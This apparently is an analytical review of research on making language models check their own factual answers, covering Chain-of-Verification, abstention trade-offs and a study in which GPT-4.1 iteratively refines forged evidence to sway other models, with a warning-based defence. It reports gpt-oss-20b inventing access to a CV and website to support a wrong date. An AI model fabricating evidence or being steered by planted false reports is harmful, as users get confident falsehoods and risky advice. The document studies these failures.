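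The researchers tested the method on Meta's Llama 65B without a search engine. They also tried a version in which the model wrote and answered its questions in one step, with the draft still in its context. The table shows the share of listed names or biographical facts that were correct.

| Task | Draft | Checked with the draft in view | Checked without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in a given profession born in a given city | 17% | 29% | 32% |
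| Harder lists, from Wikipedia categories | 12% | 15% | 22% |
| Biographies | 55.9% | 60.8% | 63.7% |

Checking helped even when the model could see its draft, and hiding the draft added another 3 to 7 points. On the first task, the model did best, at 36%, when it answered all the questions together without seeing the draft. For biographies, the researchers added a separate step in which the model compared each new answer with the draft and marked any inconsistency. This raised the score to 71.4%, so finding a contradiction and acting on it are distinct tasks for a model too.

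The method works because a model may get a fact wrong in a long answer but right when asked about it separately. On the first task, 17% of the names in the drafts were right, but the model answered about 70% of the individual checking questions correctly.

Open questions also worked better than yes-or-no questions on the harder lists, where 22% of names were correct after open questions and 19% after yes-or-no questions. ChatGPT tended to agree with whatever a yes-or-no question proposed. None of the checking questions prompts the model to find fault. The answer to "Where was she born?" can contradict the draft, but the question doesn't suggest that the draft is wrong, so it avoids the pressure that "are you sure?" creates.

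The more accurate lists also contained fewer right names. In the version that reached 36%, the average number of wrong names fell from 2.95 to 0.68, and the number of right ones fell from 0.59 to 0.38. Dhuliawala and colleagues call the second drop relatively small, although it is more than a third of the right names. The biographies shrank from 16.6 facts to 12.3, but they seem to have lost a smaller share of what was right. Multiplying the counts by the scores suggests that true facts fell only from about 9.3 to 8.8, while false ones fell from about 7.3 to 3.5.

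The model still answers the checking questions from memory. If it has learned that Bloomberg was born in New York, it will confirm the error. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) raises this risk for specialised fields such as engineering. In the 2023 tests, Llama with Chain-of-Verification scored higher on biographies overall than PerplexityAI, which could search, but PerplexityAI did better on very rare facts.

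### Newer tests on factual questions

Few recent experiments seem to tell a model to challenge its factual answers and then count its false statements. The closest one that uses retrieval is Xiao and Yu's experiment with invented authors. After a user had suggested a wrong name, four of six models were more accurate when instructed to seek opposing evidence.

Most studies without retrieval test something close to self-challenge. *Enhancing Factual Accuracy and Citation Generation in LLMs via Multi-Stage Self-Verification* (2025) has models verify their claims and supply citations. It reports that GPT-4's hallucination rate fell from 19% to 9% while its accuracy rose from 78% to 88%. Since both figures changed by ten points, GPT-4 does not seem to have improved by declining to answer. But GPT-4 dates from 2023, and a gain of that size on one set of complex questions needs to be replicated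 with current models.

How useful a self-check is can depend on the kind of question. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) had small models judge their own answers and compared these judgements with a simpler signal, the probability the model had given its answer. For three models, the judgements separated right answers from wrong ones much better than the probabilities did on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions, and a model that has learned a misconception will tend to approve it when checking its own answer. On these questions, the advantage was much smaller and often negative.

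More thinking does not reliably help either. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) tested 14 reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on factual questions to be answered from memory, and varied how long the models thought. Most models did not become more accurate when they thought longer. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, longer thinking raised the share of questions answered wrongly by 9 percentage points for GPT-5 and 25 for gpt-oss-20b.

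Of gpt-oss-20b's new wrong answers on SimpleQA, 95% were to questions it had declined, rather than answered correctly, when it thought only briefly. *AbstentionBench* (2025), which covers 20 datasets, similarly reports that training or prompting models to reason made them more accurate but worse at recognising when they should not answer.

One of gpt-oss-20b's traces shows how this can happen. The model was asked what year a man received an honour from AAAI, an association for AI research. After brief thought, it declined to answer. With more time, it guessed "maybe in 2005" and wrote as if it could consult the man's CV and the association's website, though it had access to neither. It ended up fairly sure of 2005, which was wrong. Confirmation bias produced this hallucination, since the model invented evidence for a date it had already proposed.

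Zhao and colleagues offer a second, less convincing sign of confirmation bias. On SimpleQA, the wrong answer first appeared 46% of the way through a short trace but 17% of the way through a long one. A trace several times longer would show a drop like this even if the model guessed after the same number of words. Zhao and colleagues also point out that extra thinking cannot supply an arbitrary fact, such as a birthday, that the model never learned.

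### Withheld answers that look like success

Two of the 14 models, Grok-3 mini and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, hallucinated less when they thought for longer. But when Grok-3 mini stopped giving a wrong answer on SimpleQA, it gave the right one only 7% of the time and declined to answer the other 93%. Declining is often the best response, but it can also make a method look better than it is.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. After a challenge, it gives 50 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and withholds 30. The last row of the table shows the result of withholding 30 of the original answers at random instead.

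| | Right | Wrong | Withheld | Error rate among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the challenge | 60 | 40 | 0 | 40% |
| After the challenge | 50 | 20 | 30 | 29% |
| Withholding 30 at random | 42 | 28 | 30 | 40% |

The challenge lowers the error rate from 40% to 29%, so a paper could report that it cut hallucination by more than a quarter, or that it halved the number of wrong answers from 40 to 20. Both statements are true, but the user also loses ten right answers. Withholding 30 answers at random would remove 12 wrong ones, although it would leave the error rate unchanged.

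Whether the challenge was worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses c points, the challenge changes the total from 60 − 40c to 50 − 20c, which is an improvement when c is more than ½. That trade would make more sense for a doctor checking a dose than for someone brainstorming café names.

Different responses to the challenge can also produce the same totals. The model may have withheld 10 right answers and 20 wrong ones, which would show good judgement. Or it may have corrected 10 wrong answers, then withheld 10 other wrong answers and 20 right ones, twice as many right answers as wrong. In both cases, the totals are 50 right, 20 wrong and 30 withheld.

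A study therefore has to report how many answers were right, wrong and withheld before and after the challenge, on the same questions, and how many moved from each group to each other group. A useful comparison is a rule that takes less compute and withholds the same number of answers, such as dropping those in which the model had the lowest confidence. For long texts, the study should give the number of true statements that remain as well as the share of statements that are true.

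Most of the totals come from Şenol (2026), *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, in which eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 5 Sonnet, were given 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA. In the main version of the method, a model lists the information it needs for a question, rates its confidence in each item from 0 to 1, and answers only if the average is at least 0.9. The model assesses its knowledge in advance and does not look for evidence against an answer, so this only tests a method related to the self-challenge loop.

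Compared with ordinary step-by-step prompting, wrong answers fell from 13.1% of all questions to 8.9%, and accuracy among the answers given rose from 86.9% to 89.7%. Both measures improved in all eleven models. But the models answered only 87.6% of the questions, so right answers fell from 86.9% of all questions to about 79%. The models lost roughly two right answers for every wrong one they avoided, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does about twice as much harm as a right one does good. Şenol classifies 69% of the withheld answers as "lost value", which is consistent with this ratio.

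The models were somewhat better than chance at choosing which answers to withhold. The method left 8.9% of questions with wrong answers, while withholding the same number of answers at random would have left 11.5%. The method used three prompts per question instead of one.

Other tests favor abstention by design. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) includes 100 questions for which the model receives no supporting text and should always decline, so a program that declined everything would score 100% on them. On a different test, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini declined 10% of the questions they could have answered. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) reports a similar problem, particularly with small models, for a method that declines whenever a model's repeated answers disagree.

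### Invented and forged counter-evidence

A model that looks for counter-evidence can also make new errors or pick them up from its sources. A model that can invent a CV to support a date can invent a source that contradicts a correct date. GPT-4 did something like this in graph colouring, when it raised objections based on links that did not exist. On factual questions, the published tests mostly count false statements in the final answer, so they miss cases where a false objection leads a model to withdraw a true statement.

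Search reduces the risk that a model will invent facts, but the documents it finds may be false. In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how readily models believe well-made false evidence. They had GPT-4.1 write 4,800 false claims based on real news articles in eight fields, including health and sport. Easy claims contradicted known facts outright, medium ones mixed accurate context with invented details, and hard ones stayed close to the article but distorted its meaning.

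GPT-4.1 then produced supporting evidence for each claim in three roles. As planner, it wrote a first version, such as an expert's statement or a leaked report. As reviewer, it looked for anything that conflicted with well-known facts, and as refiner, it rewrote those passages while keeping the misleading message. It repeated the review and rewriting for several rounds, using self-criticism to remove signs that might reveal the deception to a reader.

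Each tested model rated how far it believed the claim, from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe). These are the averages for the hard claims:

| Model | No evidence | First version of the evidence | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.94 | 1.72 | 3.91 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.39 | 2.27 | 4.07 |
| Llama3-8B | 2.00 | 1.79 | 3.39 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.90 | 2.02 | 3.69 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.56 | 2.68 | 3.85 |
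| Qwen-turbo, with reasoning | 2.03 | 2.15 | 4.05 |
| Qwen-turbo, without reasoning | 2.09 | 2.23 | 3.36 |

Crude evidence barely changed the models' beliefs, and it made GPT-5 more sceptical. Refined evidence moved every model from disbelief to above the midpoint of the scale. Wan and colleagues report an average increase of 93% across all three levels of difficulty, but percentages mean little on a scale that starts at 1. On the hard claims, the increase was between 1.3 and 2 points. GPT-5 also changed 29% of its recommendations on 800 requests for advice after it saw the false evidence, often from cautious to risky.

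Reasoning made Qwen-turbo easier to mislead. With reasoning on, its belief in the claims started slightly lower than with reasoning off but ended 0.7 points higher, perhaps because the model worked out how the pieces of evidence supported one another. The researchers also argue that larger models are more susceptible, because Qwen2.5-72B believed the claims more than Qwen2.5-32B did. The table does not support this, since the larger model already believed them more without any evidence, and the evidence changed its belief less.

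It is also unclear how much of the change was a mistake. Human experts found 89.5% of the evidence credible, and a reader who receives several credible reports and cannot check them has good reason to believe a claim more. The experiment shows that a model cannot detect good forgeries by reading them, and most people probably could not either. One forged report against a correct hypothesis may be enough to mislead an agent looking for counter-evidence, since a single refined piece of evidence raised GPT-5's rating by 85%.

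In the proposed remedy, Deceptive Intent Shielding, a second model warns the first, before it reads the evidence, what the evidence seems designed to make the reader believe, and how, for example by citing facts selectively. With GPT-4.1 writing the warnings, GPT-5's average rating of the hard claims fell from 3.91 to 2.81, which reverses a little over half of the effect. The rating fell only to 3.37 when GPT-5 wrote the warnings, and to 3.51 when Qwen2.5-72B did. GPT-4.1 had also written the false evidence, which may have helped it recognise the deception, and a real agent would seldom get its warnings from the model that wrote the false evidence.

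Wan and colleagues argue that deceptive intent is easy to detect, because GPT-5 classed about 99% of the false evidence as supporting its claim, directly or indirectly. But honest evidence for a true claim also supports its claim, so this does not show that GPT-5 can distinguish deception from ordinary argument. The ratings with and without warnings cover only false claims, so any warning that made a model less likely to accept claims would look like an improvement. The missing test would attach the same kind of warning to genuine reports of true claims and count how many of those claims the model stops accepting. Until someone runs it, checking where a report came from and whether an independent source confirms it is a safer defence than guessing its author's motives.
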